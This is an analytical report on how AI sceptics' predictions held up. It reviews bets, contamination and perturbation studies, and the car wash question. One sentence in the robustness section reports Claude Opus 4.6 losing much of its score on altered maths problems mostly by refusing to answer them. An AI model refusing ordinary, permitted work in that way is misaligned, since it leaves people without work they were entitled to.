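In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few published in 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave odds of three to one, which made sense only if he thought he had at least a 75% chance of winning. In a February 2026 blog post, "Mathematics in the Library of Babel", he wrote that he now expected to lose.

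Litt told readers that his forecast had changed and that he had underestimated the models that already existed. Under the terms of the bet, he could easily have held out. He was the judge of whether the papers were good enough, he had about four years left, and he could have said only that no AI had yet written such a paper.

### Whether the stakes mattered

The money probably didn't prompt any of these concessions. The sums were small for people with reputations to protect, and Caplan's $500 gave him a reason to put off conceding. Hofstadter had made no bet, but he gave up more of his old view than any of the others.

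Written terms seem to have helped more. Caplan had published his grading scale and answer key, so once he had marked GPT-4's answers he could hardly deny that it had earned an A. Vitor had agreed to the prompts in advance, so he could not say afterwards that the one with the astronaut and the fox had been too easy. The terms also bound Alexander, the eventual winner, who had to withdraw his first claim to have won when the pictures didn't match the prompts. Chen's staff, whom the terms didn't mention, graded those pictures. Both sceptics had accepted judges who leaned towards the other side. Vitor's terms named Gwern, who had long argued that larger models would keep improving, and Caplan accepted Tabarrok, the colleague whose optimism he had set out to test.

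These four cases can't show that betting makes people more honest, because people who agree to bet in public have already accepted that they might be wrong and might have conceded without a bet. Testing this would require comparing similar claims by similar people, some with bets and some without. The cases also became well known largely because the sceptic lost or expected to lose, so they can't show how often sceptics' forecasts fail.

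Caplan, Vitor and Litt also had to revise fewer of their beliefs to concede than LeCun or Chomsky would. Someone who loses a dated forecast can say that progress came faster than expected and keep most of what they believed about how models work, but conceding an impossibility claim means saying which part of the theory behind it was wrong.

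## Whether the models learned the task or only the example

Few of the other authors conceded as readily as the bettors. When a model does a task that a critic had ruled out, the critic usually replies that the model had been trained on the example, or that it would fail on a slightly changed version. Researchers have tested both replies many times since 2022.

### Gary Smith's overnight corrections

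In January 2022 the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. It answered yes twice and no once, and once replied with a question about whether he had a TV. On 18 March he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning both times. He then made up new questions. GPT-3 answered that a banana is easier to catch than an angry cat because it is smaller, and that a box is easier to catch because it is larger. The next day it gave better reasons for both.

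Smith described these exchanges in *The AI Illusion* (Mind Matters, 2022). He had read that OpenAI used about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, and he concluded that they were probably writing good answers to the questions GPT-3 had got wrong. He thought GPT-3's answers to slightly reworded questions confirmed this. GPT-3 now recommended a match over a bat for starting a campfire, but it didn't choose between a match and a box.

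Smith soon admitted that he was mistaken. The statistician Andrew Gelman had repeated the charge in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, and later added OpenAI's denial that it hired copywriters "to edit generated answers". The contractors had written sample answers and ranked the model's own, and OpenAI had trained the model further on this data. Such training affects the model's answers to every question rather than storing a reply to a particular one.

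A commenter on Gelman's post found the likely cause of the overnight change. Smith's answers from 18 March matched an older version of the model and those from 19 March matched a newer one, so he had probably switched versions without noticing. Another reader asked the campfire question several times and got different answers, including that either a match or a bat would do. That last answer suggests that nobody had written in a response by hand.

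Smith was right to try neighbouring questions, but he needed more of them. Even a generally improved model gets some questions wrong, so one bad answer about a box doesn't show that the model was patched. A better check is to write, say, 50 new questions similar to the published ones and give both sets to the old and new models. A general improvement would raise the scores on both sets, while a patch would raise only the score on the published one.

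### Changing a riddle

The same reasoning applies to answers a model has memorised from the web. In a well-known riddle, a patch of lilies doubles in area every day and covers a lake on day 48. The question is when it covered half the lake, and the answer is day 47. Researchers can change such a question in several ways.

| Change | New version | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Algae double in area every day and fill a pond on day 48. When was it half full? | Day 47 |
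| Changed number | The lilies cover the lake on day 30. | Day 29 |
| Fresh instance | The number of people who know a rumour triples every hour, and the whole town knows it by 9 pm. When did a third of the town know? | 8 pm |
| Altered premise | The lilies start from nothing and add the same area every day. | Day 24 |
| Altered premise | The lilies double every two days. | Day 46 |

A model that has memorised "day 47" will pass the paraphrase and fail when the number changes. One that has learned to subtract a day will pass the first two versions but fail both altered premises. People who get the original riddle wrong usually halve 48 and say day 24, so a solver who does the same would get the fourth version right by accident. Neither reciting nor halving gives day 46, the answer to the third version.

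Altered premises also allow a rough estimate of how often a model recites. Suppose it recites the familiar answer to a share c of the questions and solves the rest with probability s. It then scores c + (1 − c)s on the original questions and (1 − c)s on the altered ones, where the familiar answer is wrong. The difference between the two scores is c. This works only if the altered questions are as hard as the originals, and disputes about such experiments are usually over whether they are.

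### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues applied this method to 11 tasks. They asked GPT-4 and three other models to add two-digit numbers in base 9, to predict what programs would do in a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. Base 9 has no digit 9, so 4 + 5 gives 0 with 1 carried, and 34 + 25 is 60, not 59.

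A model might fail an altered task because it had missed the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added easy comprehension checks, such as asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones. Giving it up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which is good evidence that they relied partly on what was common in their training text. Base 16 needs six extra digits, so it is hard to see why it should be easier than base 11, except that programmers use it and write about it. The study didn't test people, and anyone who grew up with base 10 might also find base 9 harder, but that wouldn't explain why the models did better in some unfamiliar bases than in others.

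The models didn't rely entirely on memorized examples. They beat guessing on most of the altered tasks, and models that did well on the ordinary version of a task tended to do well on the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum". People on both sides often cite the paper less accurately than this.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar drop in small models trained with reinforcement learning. When questions contained invented rules that contradicted known facts, the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model fell from 75% to 41%. If the two sets of questions were equally hard, the model was answering from memory about a third of the time. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of all 11 tasks on the leading models of 2026.

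### Grade-school arithmetic with new numbers

Iman Mirzadeh, who later co-led Apple's study of the Tower of Hanoi, made milder changes in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). He and his colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, and made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Scores fell when they tested 25 models on the variants, and they suggested that the models were not genuinely reasoning.

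Much of that evidence has since weakened. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The original comparison used just 100 questions. On a set of that size, a model whose true accuracy is 85% will often score anywhere between 78% and 92%, so a drop of a few points can be chance.

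Most of the scores moved in the same direction, which chance doesn't easily explain, since random errors should have raised about as many scores as they lowered. But Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh's team had denied. Once they allowed for this, only about half of the eight changes remained significant. As with long multiplication, a model may set up the right calculation but make a mistake in the arithmetic.

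Mirzadeh's stronger result came from adding an irrelevant clause. For example, someone bakes 40 rolls and sells 25, six of which were slightly burnt, and the question is how many are left. The answer is 15, but a model that tends to use every number may subtract the six as well. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that the largest drop Mirzadeh and colleagues found with such clauses was 65%. Larger numbers can't explain that drop, and Długosz and colleagues didn't re-examine it.

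Newer tests suggest that this weakness, too, depends on the model. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 problems, changed in seven ways at increasing strength. Distracting text caused performance to collapse only in GPT-4o mini, a small model, and the stronger models mostly handled paraphrases and new formats.

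The leading models also handle changes to much harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from an American mathematics competition in 13 ways, which lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Open models' scores fell much further, some to zero on certain alterations. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. The problems dated from 2024 and 2025, so the models may have seen the originals in training. Since the alterations left the mathematics unchanged, a good score shows that a model can handle odd formatting, but doesn't rule out that it recognised the problem and reproduced a memorised answer.

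### Alice's brother's sisters

The best evidence that contamination can fool people comes from a question a child could answer: if Alice has some brothers and some sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, wrote four versions of the question that differed only in the numbers, none of them above seven, and ran each at least 30 times with each prompt.

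Most models were right less than 40% of the time. GPT-4o averaged 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%, but accuracy varied widely between versions of the problem. GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another that required the same reasoning. The wrong answers also tended to be the same, so the voting that worked for the Tower of Hanoi would have picked them.

The researchers then changed only the question, asking how many girls there are in total. The answer is the same number, and models that had failed the original question now did well. They could evidently identify Alice as a girl and add one, but they couldn't reliably work out how many sisters her brother has.

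Nezhurina's team published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June and got nearly every version right, even with Bob in place of Alice. But it did badly on a very similar problem that the researchers had not yet released, which had both Alice and Bob in it. To see whether leaked examples could cause this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to almost perfect on the original and the Bob version, but it still failed the unreleased problem.

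The Llama experiment shows that contamination can produce this pattern, but not that it did so in Claude. A month is a short time for a new puzzle to get into a finished model, and similar riddles about siblings were already circulating. Either way, someone who had tried only the published question would have wrongly concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do this kind of problem.

Reasoning models did better but were still unreliable. On a version of the problem about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% and o1-mini 53%, and their accuracy still depended heavily on the numbers in the problem. One smaller model scored 73% on a mathematics competition but 0.3% on the friends version. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the friends version and two harder ones, with much less variation, though Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out contamination. The journal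 version of the paper appeared in January 2026 and doesn't cover any of that year's models.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, a solver sees one string change and has to change another in the same way. If "a b c" becomes "a b d", then "i j k" should become "i j l". In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including letter-string analogies, and argued that the ability had emerged from training without anyone building it in.

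Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell replied in 2024 by scrambling the alphabet. Suppose the prompt gives an alphabet that begins m, q, a, t, z. If "m q a" becomes "m q t", then "q a t" should become "q a z". A model that still uses the usual order will write "q a u". According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), they tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 136 people, and also used alphabets of symbols. The models did much worse on the changed alphabets, while the people did about as well as they had on the usual one.

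Webb's group answered in 2025 that models did better when they could run code to help with counting. That left open what a model could do without code. In November, Long, Xu and Parhi gave five current models 1,200 problems each in one scrambled alphabet (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, 2026). Half of the problems involved neighbouring letters, and half letters two places apart.

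| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

People in an earlier study got 51.5% right with letters two places apart. GPT-5.4 scored well above that, and GLM-5.3 scored below it. Some of the weaker models could not do a particular kind of problem, which their averages don't show. For example, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% right when asked to correct a sequence containing one wrong letter, with letters two places apart.

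Long and colleagues used a published benchmark, so the models might have trained on similar problems. But a model can't memorise answers for every scrambled alphabet, and one that has learned to look up the alphabet's order in the prompt is doing what Lewis and Mitchell said earlier models couldn't do reliably. The low scores are harder to interpret because the study has no results for the ordinary alphabet, so GLM-5.3 may be bad at these puzzles whatever the alphabet's order.

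### Walk or drive to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk, which would leave the car at home. The question spread quickly. IBM described a split between people who thought the answers proved that AI isn't intelligent and people who blamed the question for leaving too much out.

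In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question repeatedly. Only 11 of the 53 said to drive on the first try, and only five, including Claude Opus 4.6, did so ten times out of ten. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right. Two of the 11 were Perplexity models, which argued that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking causes more pollution than driving.

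The same page reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people said to drive. They chose between two buttons and may not have thought for long, but more than a quarter gave the answer that supposedly proves a lack of intelligence.

A correct answer isn't conclusive either, because a model might just favour driving. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card, rather than to wash their car, should walk. To test for this, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of questions about everyday choices for *The Model Says Walk*. In each pair, a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, reverses the better option. The table gives results for five of their ten models and for the people who checked the questions. "Cautious" means the choice that the hidden condition would require, such as driving. The last column was calculated from unrounded figures.

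| | Cautious when the condition applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden condition, but it often applied one that wasn't there. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was as good as people at telling whether a question had a hidden condition, and the human score is probably too high because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which most people agreed. In a separate test of seven open models, the preference for walking weakened gradually as the distance to the car wash increased, even though distance should make no difference. The need for the car made the models more likely to choose driving, but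 it didn't determine their answer.

The text around the question also affects the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly recommended driving 100 times out of 100 when the question came with a short template for structured reasoning. When the same template was part of a long commercial prompt, the model failed 20 times out of 20.

Some later models still fail. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models, 22 said to walk, including GPT-5.4 Mini, and 12 correctly said to drive. In another of Opper's polls, Perplexity's Sonar Pro answered correctly and explained that models fail "the AI car wash test" by fixating on distance. It had found the published test, so its answer doesn't show whether it would have spotted the problem itself.

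Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, therefore wrote 1,145 new traps, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 55% of them, and GPT-5.5 avoided 46%. These rates don't show how often the models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers kept the questions on which a strong model had failed. But the study does help explain the mistakes, since the models often answered correctly when asked about the relevant fact without the distracting task. On LeCun's argument from missing text, a model should instead fail because it never learned that the car has to be at the car wash.

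### Where small changes still cause failure

The robustness reply was right about GPT-3 and GPT-4 on nearly every task in these experiments. For the best models, it is now much weaker on letter strings, word problems with new names and numbers, and planning problems with meaningless names, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse. One model that does such a task robustly is enough to disprove the claim that "language models" can't, however badly GLM-5.3 does. GLM-5.3's poor results matter more to someone choosing a model to use.

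The reply that models learned only the example still holds for everyday questions with an unstated condition, at least for the models researchers had tested by July, and for some grid puzzles, where models often gave odd rules for their correct answers. It is also the hardest case to settle, for the same reason as Marcus's bet about GPT-4. Lewis and Mitchell said which change would expose the models, so GPT-5.4's scores could count against their claim, whereas someone found the car wash question after millions of people had been looking for questions that models would fail.

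Nobody has done the experiment for several of the claims that started these arguments. Contamination probably helped some models with Marcus and Davis's published questions, but no large set of fresh questions has scores for GPT-3, GPT-4 and a current model. Nobody has published pairs for the pushed-table example, although Li and colleagues have shown how to write them.

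## What the responses have in common and where they differ

The table sets the main cases side by side. The waiting times run from the claim to the first success that anyone reported.

| Author and task | Date | Kind of claim | Time until a model did it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel: the right sense of "pen" | 1960 | Impossibility claim | Over 60 years | None, as he died in 1975 |
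| Marcus: everyday questions for GPT-2 | January 2020 | Failure report | 2½ years for most, just over 3 for all | Robustness reply |
| Bender and Koller: small sums | July 2020 | Impossibility claim | Already done two months earlier | Both kept the thesis |
| LeCun: an object on a pushed table | January 2022 | Impossibility claim | Probably 14 months, but nobody tested it properly | Kept the theory, dropped the prediction |
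| Vitor: pictures of five described scenes | June 2022 | Dated forecast | 3 years | Concession |
| Hofstadter: spotting nonsense questions | June 2022 | Failure report | 5 months, by one reader's account | Broad concession a year later |
| Caplan: an A on his exams | January 2023 | Dated forecast | 2 months for one exam | Conceded the forecast but not the bet |
| Wolfram: reliable arithmetic | January 2023 | Impossibility claim | Unsettled, though o1 did fairly well after 20 months | Kept the claim and recommended tools |
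| Chomsky and colleagues: the stubborn John | March 2023 | Hedged prediction | Days | None found |
| Kambhampati and colleagues: planning | 2024 | Impossibility claim | Under a year | Called o1 a different kind of system |
| Chollet: grid puzzles | June 2024 | Impossibility claim about models that only retrieve | 6 months | Called o3 a breakthrough and a different kind of system |
| Litt: papers as good as the best of 2025 | March 2025 | Dated forecast | Unsettled | Says he expects to lose |
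| Shojaee and colleagues: tall Towers of Hanoi | June 2025 | Failure report | No published rerun on the newest models | Corrected the paper, kept the finding |

Everyone who made a dated forecast has since said that it was wrong or probably will be. Those who claimed a task was impossible have not withdrawn the claim, though Chollet came close. People who reported failures had less to withdraw, because they were describing actual outputs, such as GPT-2's answer that two trophies and one more make five.

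The time between a claim and a model doing the task seems to get shorter, from two or three years for Marcus's 2020 questions to a few months for some claims made in 2024. This is partly because any slow cases from recent years are missing, since this report can include a success for a 2024 claim only if a model managed the task within about two years. Progress may well have sped up too, but we can't tell from 13 hand-picked cases.

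Most of the replies that weren't concessions took one of two approaches. Chollet and Kambhampati narrowed the claim by treating o3 and o1 as something other than ordinary language models. Marcus and Bender disputed what a right answer shows. Either approach can be fair, but the claim that remains is usually too broad to test. For example, no single answer about a table could contradict LeCun's January 2025 statement, reported in PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*, that there was "absolutely no way" the auto-regressive models of the day would reach human intelligence.

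### Moving the goalposts

The skeptics' critics call this moving the goalposts. In a parody, a commenter on *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* had Marcus announce that AI had solved only five of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics, and that the last one would need a new approach.

The serious version of the charge is that critics treat passes and failures inconsistently. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can keep track of objects. A model with this ability would pass the critic's test 90% of the time, and one without it would pass 30% of the time, through luck or word association. By Bayes' rule, a failure should lower the critic's 20% to about 3%, and a pass should raise it to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. A critic who counts failures as strong evidence but ignores passes is therefore making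 a mistake in probability, whether or not the model has the ability.

The defence is that people often find out what a test measures only when something passes it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025), in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, recalls that when the chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people declared that it was all over for humans. But Deep Blue could only play chess. The sensible conclusion was that chess is a poor sign of general intelligence, and hardly anyone would now call that an evasion. There is also no exact definition of general intelligence that could serve as a fixed goal. If someone says that a model is as flexible as a person, it is reasonable to reply with something important that people can do and the model can't, even if last year's critics pointed to something else.

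Anyone who uses this defence has to apply it to the old failures as well. Suppose the critic decides that models without the ability would pass the test 80% of the time. A pass now raises the probability that a model has the ability from 20% to only 22%, but a failure lowers it only to 11%, instead of 3% as before. Critics rarely revise their view of the failures. If the questions about trophies and cookies were too easy for GPT-4's correct answers to show understanding, GPT-2's wrong answers were also weaker evidence against it than they seemed in 2020.

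Contamination is an exception because it changes the test between the two attempts. GPT-2 had never seen Marcus's questions, but GPT-4 might have trained on them. The early failure could therefore be good evidence about a model's ability even if the later success is not.

### How to tell a revision from an evasion

It helps to know whether the author named the stricter standard before the model succeeded. An author who didn't can still make up for it by naming a result that would now count against the view.

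Chollet does well on both counts because he recommended program search before o3 and kept publishing new tests that models could pass. Kambhampati did well in 2024 with his test using meaningless names. He has not named a comparable test result for his later "inference horizon", and neither has LeCun for his "lookup table".

Marcus had long complained that models were unreliable, but for years he didn't say how reliable a model would have to be. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on a list of specific tasks that AI might do by the end of 2027. The bet specifies a result that would count against him, though the tasks, which include writing a book of Pulitzer quality, are far harder than the question about grape juice.

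Jessica Taylor made the robustness reply in advance. In 2023 Taylor gave language models a puzzle that asked for 20 words with certain words repeated two or three times in a row. Taylor wrote that a model might well solve this exact prompt, but that "something nearby that's easy for humans" would probably defeat it in 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor (2025) marked this prediction as false and admitted underestimating progress, especially from reasoning models. Because "nearby" is vague, Taylor could have defended the prediction by pointing to another easy question that models still got wrong.

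Naming a standard early doesn't make it a fair one. Most people would fail the one in Marcus's 2022 bet about GPT-4.

### The claims that held

The table above, like any collection of contradicted claims, leaves out the ones that nobody contradicted. It also favours extreme wording. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks that crisp, provocative positions attract followers and that the attention then pushes people towards stronger positions. If he is right, the most quoted sceptical claims will tend to be bolder than what most sceptics believe, and easier to refute.

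*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) scored the claims in 474 of Marcus's blog posts, rather than only his famous failures. Claude and ChatGPT extracted 2,218 testable claims and compared them with the evidence up to March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and did best when he was specific and technical. This is good evidence that the famous failures don't represent everything he wrote. It is weak evidence about his theory of language models, because the method counts easy and hard claims equally and many of the claims were about companies and the industry.

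Another remedy is to use predictions that people wrote before the model existed. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and two sets of predictions about it survive from the year before.

### The least impressive thing GPT-4 wouldn't do

In August 2022 a user of the forum LessWrong asked readers to name the least impressive thing GPT-4 would be unable to do (*What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*, 2022). Many replies included a probability, and readers came back after the release to test some of the predictions, sometimes using Bing's chatbot, which was already running on GPT-4.

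| Predicted failure | Confidence | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining how chess would change if a pawn could move up to six squares on its first move | 70% | Wrong: it explained that pawns could promote much more easily |
| Reversing a short piece of text | 65% | Wrong: it reversed a 76-character sentence |
| Giving today's date | 90%, later 80% | Wrong: OpenAI puts the date in the prompt |
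| Recognising pictures made of keyboard characters | 85% | Mostly right: it got roughly 20%, nearly all of them simple |
| Writing limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | 80% | Right, according to the person who predicted it |
| Multiplying five-digit numbers, even with written steps | Not given | Right for a simple request, wrong when a user split the work into three prompts |
| Treating "mouse" as meaning "world" when told to | Not given | Wrong |
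| Picking up on a café review that says the place is full of bees | Not given | Mixed: three of the next four reviews mentioned bees, but the first of them didn't |
| Counting how often a word occurs in a sentence, if more than nine times | Over 60% | Untested: readers tried a sentence with five |

The first five rows have both a probability and a result. The average confidence was 76%, so about four of the five predictions should have been right, but only two were. This suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it, because even if all five probabilities were accurate and the results independent, two or fewer predictions would come true about 9% of the time. The sample also leaves out some very safe predictions, such as one made with 99% confidence that GPT-4 wouldn't run quickly on a home gaming computer.

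The bee example shows how hard it is to write a good test. The person who proposed it thought a human would expect the next review to mention the bees. Others replied that readers usually take one odd sentence in an otherwise cheerful review as a joke, and that the next customer would probably write about the tea. If they were right, a model that ignored the bees was predicting reviews well.

People in the thread also conceded more readily than the authors in the first table. The person who made the text reversal prediction wrote, "Calling my prediction a miss." The person who made the date prediction wrote, "I was wrong and this is false!", although they could easily have objected that the model was only reading the date from its prompt. That objection would have been fair from another reader, who made the same prediction and had said in advance that such a feature would be "totally uninteresting".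 None of them had published a theory that depended on the outcome, and a probability of 65% or 80% already allows for being wrong.

Readers never tested many of the other predictions, including that GPT-4 would not play Battleship well, pass for a five-year-old, or keep a secret answer fixed in Twenty Questions.

Some of the predictions can be checked against newer models. Since o1, models have been able to multiply five-digit numbers, at least when they can write out their working. One reader predicted that without writing out its working, GPT-4 wouldn't always be able to tell whether a string has an even number of 1s, and GPT-5.2 still got a five-digit string wrong. Another reader gave a 60% chance that GPT-4 would fail to add up the values of all the letters on a page, with A as 1, B as 2 and so on. Nobody seems to have run that test recently, but models in October 2026 were still very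 bad at counting the characters between two points in a long text.

### Marcus's seven predictions

On 25 December 2022, Marcus published seven predictions about GPT-4. He reviewed them two years later in *Review of past predictions* and said they had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the seventh still pending. The table gives a separate score.

| Prediction, shortened | GPT-4 | Late 2026 |
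|---|---|---|
| It will make foolish mistakes that are hard to foresee | Right | Right, though the mistakes are harder to find |
| It will solve many old test questions but reason unreliably about the physical, psychological and mathematical world | Right | Out of date for much of mathematics, still right for some everyday questions |
| It will often state falsehoods fluently | Right | It still happens, but "often" is hard to judge |
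| Other programs won't be able to rely on its output | Partly right | Mostly out of date, since models now write and run programs as part of their work |
| It won't be a general intelligence, or reliably drive a car or guide a versatile robot | Right | Disputed, because people don't agree on what general intelligence is |
| Getting it to follow human values will remain an unsolved problem | Right | Right |
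| Language models will be only part of the eventual solution, which will need more built-in structure | Too early to say | Too early to say |

Marcus's predictions held up well for GPT-4, and not only by his own assessment. As Brooks pointed out in *What Will Transformers Transform* (2023), OpenAI wrote in its report on the model that GPT-4 was "not fully reliable" and tended to make up facts. Days after the release, Marcus called GPT-4 both "amazing" and "a failure" in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* (2023), and noted that Bing was still inventing things.

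But most of the seven predictions were safe. Hardly anyone in 2022 expected the next model to make no foolish mistakes, so being right about that is weak evidence of whose theory was better. A commenter in *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* pointed out that the more confident you are that a model will fail a task, the more its success should surprise you. The person who chose reversing text made a risky prediction and was wrong. Marcus's prediction about general intelligence was riskier than the others, because some enthusiasts expected scaling to produce it quickly.

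Marcus's seventh prediction matters most for his theory. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is just a taste of a "monster" GPT-4 says Gary Marcus* reported that he expected the industry to move towards hybrid systems. Whether it has done so depends on what counts as hybrid. Companies have stopped relying on scale alone and added reinforcement learning, search and tools, but they haven't built in the kind of structured knowledge about objects, time and causes that he thought necessary.

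In the same review, Marcus admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would get another large round of funding, but it then raised money at a valuation of more than $150 billion. Like Caplan and Litt, he conceded a point that had a definite result.

### Predictions that models would soon do more

Optimists have been wrong too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main inventors of deep learning, said it was "completely obvious" that within five years the technology would be better than radiologists, and that people should stop training radiologists. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that radiologists were in greater demand than ever. That demand shows that Hinton's advice was bad, though it doesn't directly show whether software reads scans better than radiologists do.

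In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, which Taylor marked mostly false. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false as of September 2025, although by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor scored, nine overestimated AI progress and only Taylor's own underestimated it. The 12 included Marcus's correct prediction that no system would do more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage. Taylor warns that most people who make striking predictions about the near future expect a lot of progress, so this sample is biased toward overestimates, while a collection of failed impossibility claims is biased toward underestimates.

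At least one of the nine forecasts was early by only about a year. A forecaster expected a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. The best score Taylor found was 37.2%. The following November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

An optimist can keep saying "it only took a little longer" indefinitely, just as a sceptic can keep saying "it still isn't reliable". Luu found that well-known futurists often counted a prediction as a success when it had taken two to twenty times as long as they said. Supporters of one of them, Ray Kurzweil, credit him with 86% accuracy on a set of predictions that Luu scored at 7%.

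### What people infer from one performance

Brooks thinks optimists mistake performance for competence. When a person does one thing well, we can usually guess what else they can do. Someone who writes an accurate summary of a contract can almost certainly count to ten. Brooks argues that this inference fails with AI, because a program may do one thing very well and fail at closely related tasks. Hinton's forecast has this fault, since reading images well is only part of a radiologist's job.

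The warning applies equally to failures. A person who can't say how many b's are in "blueberry" probably can't do advanced mathematics either, but OpenAI's models solved a famous open problem within a year of GPT-5 getting that count wrong. Anyone who had judged the technology by that mistake would have greatly underestimated it.

Brooks didn't follow his own advice here. In the same 2023 essay, he used wrong answers about numbers and about a table that wouldn't fit in a car to support his claim that "GPT-n cannot reason", where n stands for any version. He also wrote that however large GPT models became, they would produce only variations on familiar themes unless someone attached "some other sort of engine".

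The proof that OpenAI's model found in May 2026 is hard to describe as a variation on a familiar theme. Brooks had at least named an exception in advance, for models attached to another engine. That exception is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, which changes the numbers inside the model and leaves nothing attached to it afterwards. His forecast that no viable robot will make serious use of such models runs until 2030.
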